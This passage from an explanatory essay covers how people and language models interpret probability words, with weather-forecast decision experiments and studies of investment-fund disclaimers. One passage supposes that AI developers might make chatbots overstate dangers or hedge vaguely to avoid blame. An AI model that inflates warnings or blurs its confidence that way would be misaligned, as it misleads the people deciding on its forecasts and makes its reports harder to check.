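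Readers notice when a hedge becomes more precise. Volunteers in the 2009 study who saw narrower ranges also gave narrower ranges, and 39% of their ranges fit the official scale, compared with 22% for volunteers who saw the full official ranges. Budescu and colleagues recommend keeping the seven terms but printing a range with each, and narrowing it when the evidence allows. A report could then call two events "likely" but print "66–85%" after one and "80–90%" after the other.

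### Redefining the words

Another remedy is to change the official definitions to match ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) did this with a method that Wallsten and colleagues published in 1986. People rate how well each probability fits a phrase, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A person might give 20% a high score as a meaning of "unlikely", 35% a middling score and 80% a score of zero. Averaging the scores over many people shows the probability at which one phrase replaces another as the best description.

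Ho and colleagues built their curves from the lowest, highest and best estimates given by more than 300 Americans. The resulting ranges were 75–100% for "very likely", 40–75% for "likely", 15–40% for "unlikely" and 0–15% for "very unlikely". They then tested these ranges on the answers of British and Australian participants, who could consult the IPCC's table while reading its sentences. Only about a quarter of the answers fit the IPCC's ranges and 40–50% fit the new ones, as the readers disagreed too much for any definition to fit everyone.

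The new ranges have a drawback for people who act on small chances. A "very unlikely" event could have a probability of up to 15% instead of 10%, so the orchard grower with a threshold of 5% would learn less from the phrase than before. Ordinary usage makes few distinctions at the ends of the scale, where rounding superforecasters' numbers did the most harm. Putting numbers in the sentence avoids this conflict, since writers can be as precise as they like without teaching the public a new vocabulary.

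IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting on the 2014 study for the news site SciDev.Net, quote one author who wanted the panel to consider it carefully. Another saw no reason for change, saying that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the descriptions and raised no serious objection. The lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, since people who misread "very likely" as 70% may not notice their mistake.

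Organizations that define their likelihood words often define them differently. Ho and colleagues compared official lists and found that "very likely" meant 80–95% in US intelligence, 75–85% in British defence intelligence, and at least 90% at the IPCC. The same phrase therefore has three official meanings for a reader who moves between these reports, or for a language model trained on all of them.

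### Why "possible" is the least stable word

Most of the probability words in common use at least have a recognizable central meaning. In 1990 Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of them meant. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes the notable exception, "possible", for which answers clustered near zero and near 50%. The average, about 37%, falls in neither cluster.

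This is probably because "possible" has two uses. Taken literally, it rules out only a chance of zero, so it applies to both a lottery win and a sunrise. A reader who takes it this way learns almost nothing and may assume the chance is remote. But in conversation, people seldom mention a possibility unless they think it deserves attention, so other readers may assume the event could easily go either way. Both readings are reasonable, so it would be hard to train readers to use the "correct" one. Kent avoided the problem by using "possible" only for events whose odds he could not estimate.

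"May" and "could" have the same two uses. A chatbot that writes "dockworkers may strike next month" is right whether the chance is 3% or 97%. If a rule accepts such words as a sufficient hedge, every forecast can comply, and the importer's decision depends on how she reads the word. She never reroutes if she takes "may" to mean a remote chance, even when a strike is nearly certain, and she always reroutes if she takes it to mean an even chance. The earlier comparison of hedges assumed that everybody reads a vague phrase as 50%, which understated the problem, because real readers would also disagree about what the phrase means.

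People translate negative phrases such as "unlikely" into numbers less precisely than positive ones. In 2019, Wintle and colleagues found that readings of negative phrases also matched official guidelines less often, which they attributed to the difficulty of judging the chances of something that doesn't happen. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) raises the separate concern that the IPCC's negative terms make readers doubt the evidence for a finding and the agreement among scientists. If so, a reader who sees that a large change is "unlikely" may conclude that scientists know little about it, even though they have good grounds for giving it a low probability.

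People generally prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. Vague words also help forecasters stay credible after a mistake, because nobody can disprove a claim that something "may" happen. A developer free to choose how its chatbot hedges would have the same incentive to be vague.

### Choices made from words and from numbers

In *Words or Numbers?*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) tested whether people who understand a likelihood word exactly as its author meant it act as if they had seen the number. Two hundred people in the United Kingdom drew lottery tickets, each worth 200 pence or nothing. The chance of winning appeared as a number for 51 of them and as one of the IPCC's terms for the other 149. Each participant then named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket. A computer made a random offer between 0 and 200 pence, and the ticket sold if the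 offer was higher than that price, so participants did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them.

| Chance of winning | IPCC term | Average winnings (pence) | Average price with numbers | Average price with words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | exceptionally unlikely | 2 | 75 | 76 |
| 25% | unlikely | 50 | 98 | 89 |
| 50% | about as likely as not | 100 | 120 | 109 |
| 75% | likely | 150 | 154 | 140 |
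| 99% | virtually certain | 198 | 173 | 163 |

For tickets at 50% and above, people who saw words asked a lower price than people who saw numbers, though in this simple comparison the differences could be due to chance. To separate misunderstanding from other causes, Bodenberger and Thommes also asked the word group what each term meant to them. They then took only those whose answers were close to the intended number and compared them with people of the same sex and similar age in the number group. The word group still asked 14 pence less for the 50% ticket and 23 pence less for the 75% ticket, and both differences were statistically significant. The differences for the other three tickets were not.

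Bodenberger and Thommes attribute the gap to ambiguity aversion, the tendency to avoid bets whose odds are unknown. A person who takes "likely" to mean 75% still cannot be sure that the writer meant 75%, and so pays less. If they are right, a better glossary would not close the gap completely.

People who saw numbers were still not good at pricing the tickets. Both groups asked about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning. At 50%, the word group's lower price was closer to the ticket's average winnings, so the extra caution arguably did no harm. At 75%, the caution did do harm, because the number group's price was almost exactly right and the word group's was too low. Hedging in words therefore seems to do the most harm when a forecast is favorable and fairly confident.

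In the experiments with national security officials, numbers lowered support for a hostage rescue, while here they raised the value participants placed on a lottery ticket. The two results may be compatible, because the numbers in the rescue story may have sounded worse than the words they replaced. Bodenberger and Thommes tried to remove that difference by matching participants on what they took the words to mean. Their lottery also offered only gains, whereas the importer is trying to avoid a loss. The experiment doesn't show whether doubt about a word would make her more or less willing to pay for a precaution.

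### How AI models read the words

Early language models barely understood probability words. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested models by giving them a statement, a conclusion, and two words for how probable the conclusion was, only one of which was suitable. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, chose the suitable word 46% of the time, no better than guessing. People chose it about 90% of the time. Special training raised another small model to 84%.

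Two years later, *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared newer models with a survey of 123 people. GPT-4 gave the same median values as people for "almost certain" and "about even", but its answers differed significantly from theirs on 12 of 17 expressions. For "likely", the medians differed by 15 percentage points.

Petridis and colleagues ran a broader test in August 2026, with 11 expressions and 19 models from six companies. They asked each model ten times what probability, from 0 to 100, each expression stood for, and compared the answers with the averages Mosteller and Youtz compiled. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They also agreed closely with people, and with one another, on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

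The largest disagreement was over "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People's answers formed two clusters, and the models' average is close to the higher one. Models therefore tend to treat "possible" as an even chance, while many of their readers will take it to mean a remote chance. The models also varied more on this word than on any other. When Petridis and colleagues asked for an explanation with each number, most answers became more consistent, but several leading models became less consistent about "possible", perhaps because explaining the word brought out both of its meanings.

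Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people to most other expressions. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, and the models' add up to about 96. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its readers do, they will think the risk is lower than the model estimated. A patient who reads that a side effect is "unlikely" could be falsely reassured even if the model's estimate is perfectly calibrated. The upward shift may be greater for negative words than for positive ones, but Petridis and colleagues treat this as only suggestive.

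### Turning a number into a word and back

The same researchers tested whether each model uses probability words consistently. They gave the model a number, such as 30, and asked for a word or short phrase for that probability. In a separate query, they gave it the phrase and asked for a number. A model that called 30% "unlikely" and then put "unlikely" at 20% would have an error of 10 points. They repeated this 150 times for each model, with numbers spread across the whole scale.

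Two benchmarks help to interpret the average error. The first is the error of a model that answers 50 to every question. It would be wrong by 25 points on average, because that is the average distance between 50 and a random number from 0 to 100. The second is the lowest possible error for a model that can return only *k* equally spaced numbers. Each number covers a band 100/*k* points wide, and the average distance to the middle of a band is a quarter of its width, so the lowest possible error is 25/*k*. That is about 3.6 points for seven evenly spaced terms. For a single term, such as the "possible" of a blanket hedge, it is 25 points, the same as for ignoring the question and always answering 50.

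| Model | Different numbers returned | Lowest possible error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |

Within a model family, larger models generally had smaller errors. Four small models did worse than always answering 50, and Mistral-7B's answers were indistinguishable from chance. GPT-5.5, the most consistent model, is older than the GPT-6 models that researchers have since tested on forecasting questions, so the best current systems may do better.

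A low error shows only that a model writes and reads the likelihood words consistently. If it always used "possible" for 70% and translated the word back as 70%, its error would be zero, but most people would misunderstand it. The test therefore measures the loss when the same model writes and reads a forecast, as might happen in a chain of AI agents. When a person reads the forecast, the disagreements that Budescu and colleagues measured add to that loss.

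### How models choose words for a given probability

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, July 2026) examined how language models use the IPCC's seven likelihood terms when writing. The imagined setting was a statistical system that predicts floods, cancers or other events and a language model that explains the predictions to the public. The language model received 100 probability estimates for one event. It had to choose one IPCC term for how likely the event was and one of seven phrases, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain", for how certain the prediction was. The correct certainty phrase depended on how tightly the estimates clustered, so two predictions centered on 30% could need different phrases.

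The test covered nine models. Their score, from 0 to 1, rose when they used stronger words for higher values and fell when they left available words unused. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and always chose the same term for the same input. On average, its terms were only 8 percentage points from the middle of their reference ranges. The other eight models, most of them small, scored between 0.18 and 0.78.

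No model scored above 0.40 on certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models kept choosing "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the estimates. In effect, they gave every estimate the same hedge, although nobody had told them to be vague. Stating the central probability and the amount of information behind it in the prompt did not help, so the models seem to have trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

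The low scores partly reflect how the researchers measured certainty. GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57 when they used the spread of the estimates instead. Even the least certain predictions were fairly precise. For an event with a chance near 50%, the estimates were typically about 7 points from the center in the least certain cases and less than 2 points in the most certain ones. A person might reasonably call both "somewhat certain". Cerda-Mardini and colleagues add that some of the caution could be appropriate in medical settings, and that their score penalizes a model for avoiding extreme words.

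All nine models tended to choose terms that overstated the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point on average. The upward shift that Petridis and colleagues found would predict the opposite, because a model that reads "likely" as a high number should save the word for high probabilities. The two studies used mostly different models and gave them opposite tasks. Until someone tests both tasks together, a reader cannot safely correct a model's words in either direction.

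The researchers supplied the probabilities and the models only had to describe them, so these results don't measure whether the probabilities were right or whether a model's hedges reflect its own confidence.

### A forecast of 30% from model to reader

Suppose a chatbot estimates a 30% chance that dockworkers will strike, but a rule makes it replace the number with a word. The importer with the 20% threshold should reroute her shipment, at a cost of 20, because doing nothing would cost her 30 on average.

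The AI system might choose "unlikely", which is correct on both the IPCC's scale and Directive 203's. The word means 0–33% on the IPCC's scale, with a midpoint of 16.5%, and 20–45% on Directive 203's, with a midpoint of 32.5%. The importer's threshold lies between the midpoints, so two readers who looked the word up in different official tables could act differently.

Most people don't look up what the words mean. The 149 people in Bodenberger and Thommes's word group put "unlikely" at 26.5% on average, close to the chatbot's number, and at least 61 placed it between 25 and 30%. But the answers ranged from 0 to 80%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the answers followed a bell curve, about three in ten readers would put the word below 20% and not move the shipment.

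A forecast might also satisfy a rule by using the word "possible". The table shows how the importer's cost would then depend on how she reads it, assuming the chance really is 30%.

| What the importer reads | What she takes it to mean | What she does | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | Reroutes | 20 |
| "unlikely", at the midpoint for Directive 203 | 32.5% | Reroutes | 20 |
| "unlikely", at the midpoint for the IPCC | 16.5% | Nothing | 30 |
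| "possible", as an even chance | about 50% | Reroutes | 20 |
| "possible", as a remote chance | near 0 | Nothing | 30 |

At 30%, a wrong reading costs her only 10, because the probability is close to her threshold. A wrong reading of "possible" costs more when the chatbot's estimate is near 0% or 100%. If the chatbot estimates 90% and still writes "possible", an importer who takes that to mean a remote chance does nothing and loses 90 on average, when she could have paid 20. If it estimates 3%, an importer who takes "possible" to mean an even chance pays 20 to avoid an average loss of 3. The climate reports' scale, which calls 30% "unlikely", would have required "very likely" at 90% and "very unlikely" at 3%.

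The chatbot could instead write "unlikely (30%)", so she wouldn't have to convert the word into a number. The experiments on climate reports tested printed ranges, not single figures, but many people misjudged even those ranges, so the word "unlikely" might still lead some readers to assume a probability below 30%.

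## Weather forecasts with stated probabilities

Weather experiments offer the best test of whether people decide better when a forecast states its uncertainty, because volunteers can make the same choice dozens of times and researchers can calculate what each choice costs. In most of these experiments, the volunteer decides whether to salt a town's roads on winter nights. Salting costs money, but leaving the roads unsalted brings a much larger penalty if they freeze. The volunteer's action threshold is the price of the salt divided by the penalty.

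### An average error or tonight's error

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, gave this task to 51 students at Pennsylvania State University, who played three games of 30 nights each. Salting cost 1,000 tokens. The penalty for an icy road ranged from 2,000 tokens on Saturdays to 10,000 on Wednesdays, so the probability of ice above which salting was worthwhile ranged from 50% down to 10%. Each student received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left from one randomly chosen game.

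All participants saw a forecast of the overnight low. One group of 17 learned only that the forecasts were wrong by about 2°F on average, a blanket hedge because it was the same every night. A second group of 19 saw the typical error for each night, and a third group of 15 also saw the chance of freezing.

The typical error on a given night can determine whether salting the roads is worthwhile. Suppose the forecast is 34°F on a Thursday, when the threshold for salting is about 17%. If the typical error that night is 1°F, the chance of freezing is about 2%, and salting wastes money. If it is 4°F, the chance is about 31%, and the roads need salt. A student who knows only the average error of 2°F would put the chance at 16% in either case and leave the roads unsalted.

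Students who knew each night's error made better choices. Their expected profit, which leaves out luck, averaged 15,590 tokens a game, compared with 14,180 for students who knew only the average error. They also took less risk, with about 31% less variance in their profits. Students who were also told the probability of freezing had an expected profit of 15,840, but this further increase could be due to chance. The three groups' actual winnings were almost identical, because the temperatures drawn for the games happened to hide the effect of their different choices.

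Most of the gain came in the first game. There, the best strategy and a simple rule of salting whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing led to different choices on six nights out of 30. In the later games they differed on only two or three nights, so knowing the nightly error helped less.

### The road-salting experiments

*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) compares probabilities with direct advice, using a longer version of the road-salting task. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the road-salting experiments in full. In the main experiment, 304 psychology students at the University of Washington decided whether to salt the roads on each of 120 simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000 of play money and an untreated freeze cost $6,000,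 so salting saved money on average whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more.

All the students saw a single forecast temperature, and one group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw a recommendation from a computerized aid instead of the probability. The aid correctly recommended salting when the chance of freezing was 17% or higher.

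For half the nights, LeClerc kept the forecast temperatures the same but doubled the spread of actual temperatures around them, which raised the average error from 3.3°F to 6.5°F. The table shows how much more the students' choices cost per night, on average, than the best possible choices. It covers the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first.

| What students saw | Extra cost, accurate forecasts | Extra cost, inaccurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
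|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.14 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.21 |
| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.58 |
| Temperature and days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.82 |

Over both halves, the percentage reduced the extra cost by about three-quarters of a standard deviation compared with the temperature alone. Both ways of stating the chance also raised trust. The advice produced no statistically significant improvement in cost or trust.

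When the forecasts became less accurate, the average chance of freezing rose from 25% to 36%, but only students who saw the probabilities could see the increase. LeClerc compared 22 nights on which salting was the right choice at both levels of accuracy. Students with probabilities salted on 64% of those nights when the forecasts were accurate and 72% when they were less accurate. Students without probabilities salted less often as accuracy fell, dropping from 63% to 58%, apparently because they had lost trust in the forecasts. A disclaimer that forecasts can be wrong would have been the same at both levels of accuracy, so it could not have helped students see that they should salt more often.

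The benefit depended on students seeing the better forecasts first. Among the 134 who saw the inaccurate ones first, stating the probability improved neither decisions nor trust, even after the forecasts got better.

Percentages also made some decisions worse. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw it as a percentage salted 35% of the time, compared with 49% for those who saw only a temperature. A figure such as 20% probably sounded too small to worry about. Few students worked out the threshold from the costs, and those who reported using a percentage cut-off put it at 31% on average. People with low thresholds, like the orchard grower, could make the same mistake even when the forecast is perfectly calibrated.

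A student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have beaten the average of every group. Salting every night cost only $76 a night more than the best possible choices when the forecasts were accurate, and it was the best possible policy when they were not. LeClerc's payment rule may explain some of the students' gambling. They earned real money only if they finished with more than constant salting would have left them, so salting every night earned them nothing, and a student who fell behind could lose nothing more by gambling.

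The aid could have saved the students from such errors, but they stopped following its advice after only three nights on average. It advised salting on 42 of 60 nights in the accurate half, and the roads froze on only 17 of those. In a second experiment, with 169 students, LeClerc explained the arithmetic behind the advice to some participants and the long-run benefit of following it to others. Neither explanation significantly improved their results or their trust. In a third, with 178 students, those who saw both advice and a probability spent $67 to $87 less per night than those who saw only a temperature. Since no group in that experiment saw a probability without advice, the comparison doesn't show how much the advice contributed.

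### False alarms

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how people respond to warnings that usually prove unnecessary. LeClerc's thesis describes 354 students deciding whether to salt roads over 60 nights. The penalty was cut to $5,000, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A decision aid advised salting at a chance of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of the students who received advice also saw the chance of freezing. Students who received neither the advice nor the probability spent an average of $1,084 a night, counting expected penalties.

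| Chance at which the aid advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Cost with advice alone | Cost with advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 of 60 | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 of 60 | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 of 60 | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 of 60 | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

The aid with the 10% setting nearly always gave a warning. Anyone who obeyed it would have spent about $963 a night, less than the average for any group. But the students did not obey it, and they spent as much as people who had no advice. A near-constant warning can fail even when it is worth following, because people stop paying attention to it.

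Roulston and the statistician Leonard Smith had suggested that forecasters could win back trust by issuing warnings only at higher probabilities. Raising the aid's setting from 20% to 30% saved $16 a night, which could easily be chance. Leaving the setting at 20% and showing the probability saved $59, or about 0.9 standard deviations. It also made students more likely to follow the advice. Their trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83 on a six-point scale, though the increase was not quite statistically significant.

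Average trust was highest at the 40% setting, though still only 2.76 out of 6. The aid gave fewer false alarms at that setting but also missed many freezes. The students' decisions matched its advice no more closely than those of students who never saw it. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

These experiments only partly resemble real choices. The researchers drew the temperatures from the same distributions that produced the probabilities, so the probabilities were calibrated by design. The students learned the outcome immediately and tried again, whereas a family deciding whether to flee a hurricane may face that choice once in a lifetime, with no agreed price for a house or a life. Real warnings often fail to persuade people. LeClerc notes that 40% of residents ignored mandatory evacuation orders before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of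 "certain death". But people stay for many reasons, and no experiment has shown that a probability would have persuaded them to leave.

The students also could not postpone a decision, as people often do when they are unsure. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a hypothetical scenario in which students who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than students who knew. Some would have paid a small sum to put off the choice. Outside the laboratory, a hedge could also lead people to delay decisions, and the delay would sometimes do more harm than a wrong decision.

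The students, mostly about 19 years old, may not represent other forecast users either. In *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty*, 462 people did a salting task. Medical students and doctors did better overall, with average costs of $1,022, compared with $1,061 for non-medical participants.

### Forecasts that lean toward rain

A forecast that varies from day to day can still mislead if the forecaster shifts the stated probability. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared about 169,000 of the channel's forecasts with what happened at 42 locations between November 2004 and January 2006. The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of same-day rain 4,930 times, and rain fell on only 5.5% of those occasions. Same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated.

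Suppose a café owner can pay 10 to cover her terrace and avoid a loss of 100 if it rains. Covering it is worthwhile if the chance of rain is above 10%. She sees a forecast of 20% and pays for the cover, but the actual chance is 5.5%, so leaving the terrace open would cost her only 5.5 on average. The inflated forecast leads her to act at a lower chance of rain than she intends, without her knowledge. A neighbor with a threshold of 30% would leave his terrace open at either probability, so he loses nothing from the bias.

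LeClerc, citing Murphy, writes that forecasters tend to overstate the chance of bad weather because people consider a missed storm more serious than a false alarm. A forecaster who does this takes part of the decision away from the user. AI developers could be tempted to do the same if they expected more blame for a missed danger than for a needless warning.

Bickel and Kim, however, suspected the forecasters' software. The Weather Channel's staff changed a forecast's description, such as from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and a program then adjusted the probabilities as little as possible to fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all such chances as nearly equivalent. If so, it damaged resolution as well as calibration, and correcting 20% to 5.5% would repair only the calibration.

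The channel's longer-range forecasts had a different fault. They needed to be closer to the base rate of rain, about 21%, whereas same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% did not. For eight days ahead, the channel's computers gave a 60% chance of rain about a quarter of the time and almost never gave 50%. At nine days, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time, depending on the probability stated, so a forecast of 60% was far too high. The forecasts for both days had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of the base rate.

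Readers cannot correct for such errors with one rule about weather forecasters. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million rain forecasts from 2008 to 2010. On average, the US National Weather Service (NWS) understated the chance of rain. In the warm months, its forecasts for three days ahead averaged 16%, but rain fell 22% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because the NWS website did not display a chance of 0% and usually omitted 10%, and the researchers counted blanks as zero, as they thought most users would. The Weather Channel's next-day forecasts still tended to overstate the chance of rain, though only slightly in the warm months, while its forecasts for three to seven days ahead tended to understate it.

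### Do people punish forecasters who admit doubt?

Forecasters may shade a forecast, or leave out its uncertainty, because they believe the public prefers confident experts. The students' higher trust in forecasts with probabilities is evidence against this belief. Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested it more directly in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, through 11 studies with 4,806 participants. The participants predicted uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches. They received advice and then either rated it or chose between two advisers.

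Participants gave clearly lower ratings to advisers who opened with "I am not sure, but" than to advisers who sounded confident. They did not mark advisers down for giving a range or a numerical probability, or for saying that one outcome was "more likely" than another. Participants seem to have taken "I am not sure" as a sign that the adviser was less competent, and a probability as a description of the event itself. An adviser can therefore say with assurance that a team has a 60% chance of winning.

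The way advisers word uncertainty still matters. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants disliked it when a confident-sounding adviser added "probably". But when choosing between two advisers, most were inclined to pick the one whose advice included uncertainty.

People who like an adviser may still ignore the advice, so later experiments measured whether participants followed it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted scores in American professional sports. After making their own predictions, participants saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance that two football teams would score between 30 and 60 points in total. In most of the studies, participants then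 submitted either their own prediction or the adviser's and earned a bonus for accuracy. In 11 of the 12 studies, those who saw an interval followed the advice more often, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

This is good news for forecasters who want people to listen to them, but it doesn't show that intervals help people decide when to do so. The effect was much the same for good and bad advice. Within each of the ten sports studies, the interval was also equally wide for every game (in the football studies, for example, 15 points either side of the best guess). Participants could learn from it how large the errors usually were, much as they could from the average error in the first salting experiment, but not which guesses deserved more trust.

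A hedge should make people doubt the number without making them doubt the forecaster's honesty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) found roughly this pattern. Numerical uncertainty made people less confident in the figure, but as Gaertig and Simmons report, there was no evidence that a range reduced trust in the scientific source.

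Forecasters may gain credibility by varying their confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who judged advisers on several predictions took such variation as a sign of expertise. Advisers could seem more expert by lowering their average confidence, provided they also varied it more. Less reflective people took a single confident forecast as a sign of expertise, while more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation justified it. A rule that imposes the same level of doubt on every forecast would remove the variation that made these advisers seem expert.

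## Compulsory warnings on investment forecasts

US investment law already requires the same expression of doubt however strong the evidence is. Mutual funds pool many people's money to buy shares and bonds. When a fund advertises its past returns, Rule 482 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, requires the advertisement to warn that past performance does not guarantee future results, that investors may lose money, and that current performance may differ from the figures shown. The warning is the same for a fund that got lucky as for a low-cost fund that will probably keep doing well.

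Taha (2019) argues in *Exploiting Pre-Existing Beliefs* that advertising a fund's past returns implies a forecast. People assume that an advertiser mentions only what is relevant to buying the product, and a fund's past returns are relevant only if they help to predict its future ones. Share funds that beat their peers generally don't keep doing so, but companies mostly advertise those that have. Taha cites a study of two financial magazines in which the advertised funds had beaten similar funds by almost 6% over the previous year and then attracted 20% more new money than similar funds without advertisements.

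### Investors who accept the warning and chase returns anyway

Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested whether the SEC's wording counteracts the implied forecast. The participants were more than 500 business, law and undergraduate students at two universities, according to Financial Advisor's *Mutual Fund Ads Called Misleading*. Each read one version of an advertisement for a fictional fund, based on a real advertisement from *Money* magazine. Some versions had no warning, and the others varied in how strong and how prominent the warning was. Participants then said how likely they were to invest and what returns they expected.

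The standard warning did not affect the returns people expected or their willingness to invest. Marotta On Money's *Past performance is no guarantee of future results* reprints a stronger version, which said not to expect the performance to continue. It explained that funds that had outperformed their peers generally did not do so again, and that strong results were "often a matter of chance". This version reduced both expected returns and willingness to invest, though it did not deter everyone.

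The standard wording fails even when people notice it. Johnson, Tellis and VanBergen (2021), in *Fooled by Success*, showed 167 people advertisements for two funds with equal average returns, which rose steadily in one fund and followed no pattern in the other. Average preference for the rising fund, on a nine-point scale, increased with the length of its record, from 5.6 for four quarters to 7.0 for eleven. The SEC's warning made no detectable difference, although 81% of those who saw it later recognized it. With only about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

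Participants also agreed with the warning whether or not they had seen it. When Johnson and colleagues asked what it meant, the most popular answer was that past performance is "a helpful but uncertain indicator" of future performance. People tended to reject the idea that the warning meant past performance is irrelevant. Their interpretation was reasonable, because "does not guarantee" rules out only a probability of 100%. An investor who thinks a winning fund has an 80% chance of winning again can accept the warning and still buy the fund.

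Experience doesn't solve the problem either. In *Persistence is futile* (Weiss-Cohen, Newall and Ayton, 2021), 1,600 Americans chose between two simulated funds 60 times, with real money at stake. Both funds earned the monthly return of a US share index plus random noise, so the only lasting difference between them was the annual fee, which was always on screen. The fees were 0.1% and 0.7% for index funds, which try to match the market, and 0.5% and 1.5% for active funds, which try to beat it. Some participants saw the standard warning. In two of the three experiments, others saw a warning that some people invest on past performance but "funds with low fees have the highest future results". The table shows how often participants chose the cheaper fund after their first choice.

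| Participants and type of fund | No warning | Standard warning | Warning about fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had bought shares before, index funds | 86.4% | 83.5% | not tested |
| Had bought shares before, active funds | 79.2% | 78.4% | 91.0% |
| Had never bought shares, index funds | 65.9% | 66.3% | 89.4% |

The standard warning had no significant overall effect in any of the experiments. It did some harm to people who knew little about finance, who chose the expensive fund more often when they saw the warning. With active funds, it made participants more inclined to follow the previous month's winner.

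### What a better fixed warning can do

The warnings that worked were also blanket hedges, since every participant in a group read the same words. They could work because all the advertisements encourage the same mistake. If high past returns are a poor guide for nearly every fund, one sentence can correct readers' view of all the funds. The warning about fees does more, because it directs investors to a number that differs between funds and predicts which will do better. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues designed their study so that this advice was correct, but research on real funds also supports choosing low fees.

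A blunt warning can overstate its case. Johnson and colleagues tested the statement that funds "cannot perform any better than luck" and that their past performance is therefore irrelevant. Among 120 people, it lowered the average intention to buy from 6.6 to 5.7 on a nine-point scale, while moving the warning to the top of the page had no effect. But the researchers acknowledge that some funds do perform persistently better than others because their costs differ. Putting the same kind of statement on every AI forecast would be a bigger mistake if some of the forecasts were good, because readers who believed it would discard the good ones along with the bad.

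Stronger wording may also change what people say more than what they do. In another experiment by Johnson and colleagues, 70 people divided an imaginary $1,000 between funds with longer and shorter records of success. The blunt warning removed their stated preference for the longer record, but they still put an average of $541 into that fund, compared with $604 under the SEC's wording. That difference could be due to chance. Taha doubts that even his stronger warning would work as well outside the laboratory, because participants were told to read the advertisements and people normally skim them.

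*Evidence on the effects of mandatory disclaimers in advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviews 18 experiments on other compulsory warnings. The required messages were useless or harmful in all 15 experiments that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions.

*Mutual Fund Performance Advertising* (Palmiter and Taha, 2012) recommends that the SEC at least strengthen its warning and consider banning advertisements of past returns, as it once did. US regulators made a similar change for cigarettes. They first let companies advertise "additive-free" tobacco with a disclaimer that it was no safer, but in 2017 the maker of Natural American Spirit agreed to drop the phrase. The argument for a ban depends on the advertised claim having no legitimate use, which is plausible for a fund's run of high returns. It would not justify stopping an AI system from making forecasts that distinguish likely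 events from unlikely ones.

The SEC's *Jargon in Consumer Information* cites Johnson and colleagues and accepts that the past-performance disclaimer can be ineffective. Rule 482 still requires the disclaimer, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Tweaks Fund Ad Rules*, a summary of a 2025 regulatory document.

### The safe harbor for company forecasts

Companies that forecast their own sales or profits face a different rule. Nobody forces them to add a warning, but a good one can protect them from lawsuits. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created this protection, known as a safe harbor. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, investors who sue over a forecast cannot win if any of these conditions holds:

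- The company labeled the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results materially different.
- The forecast was immaterial, meaning too unimportant to matter to investors.
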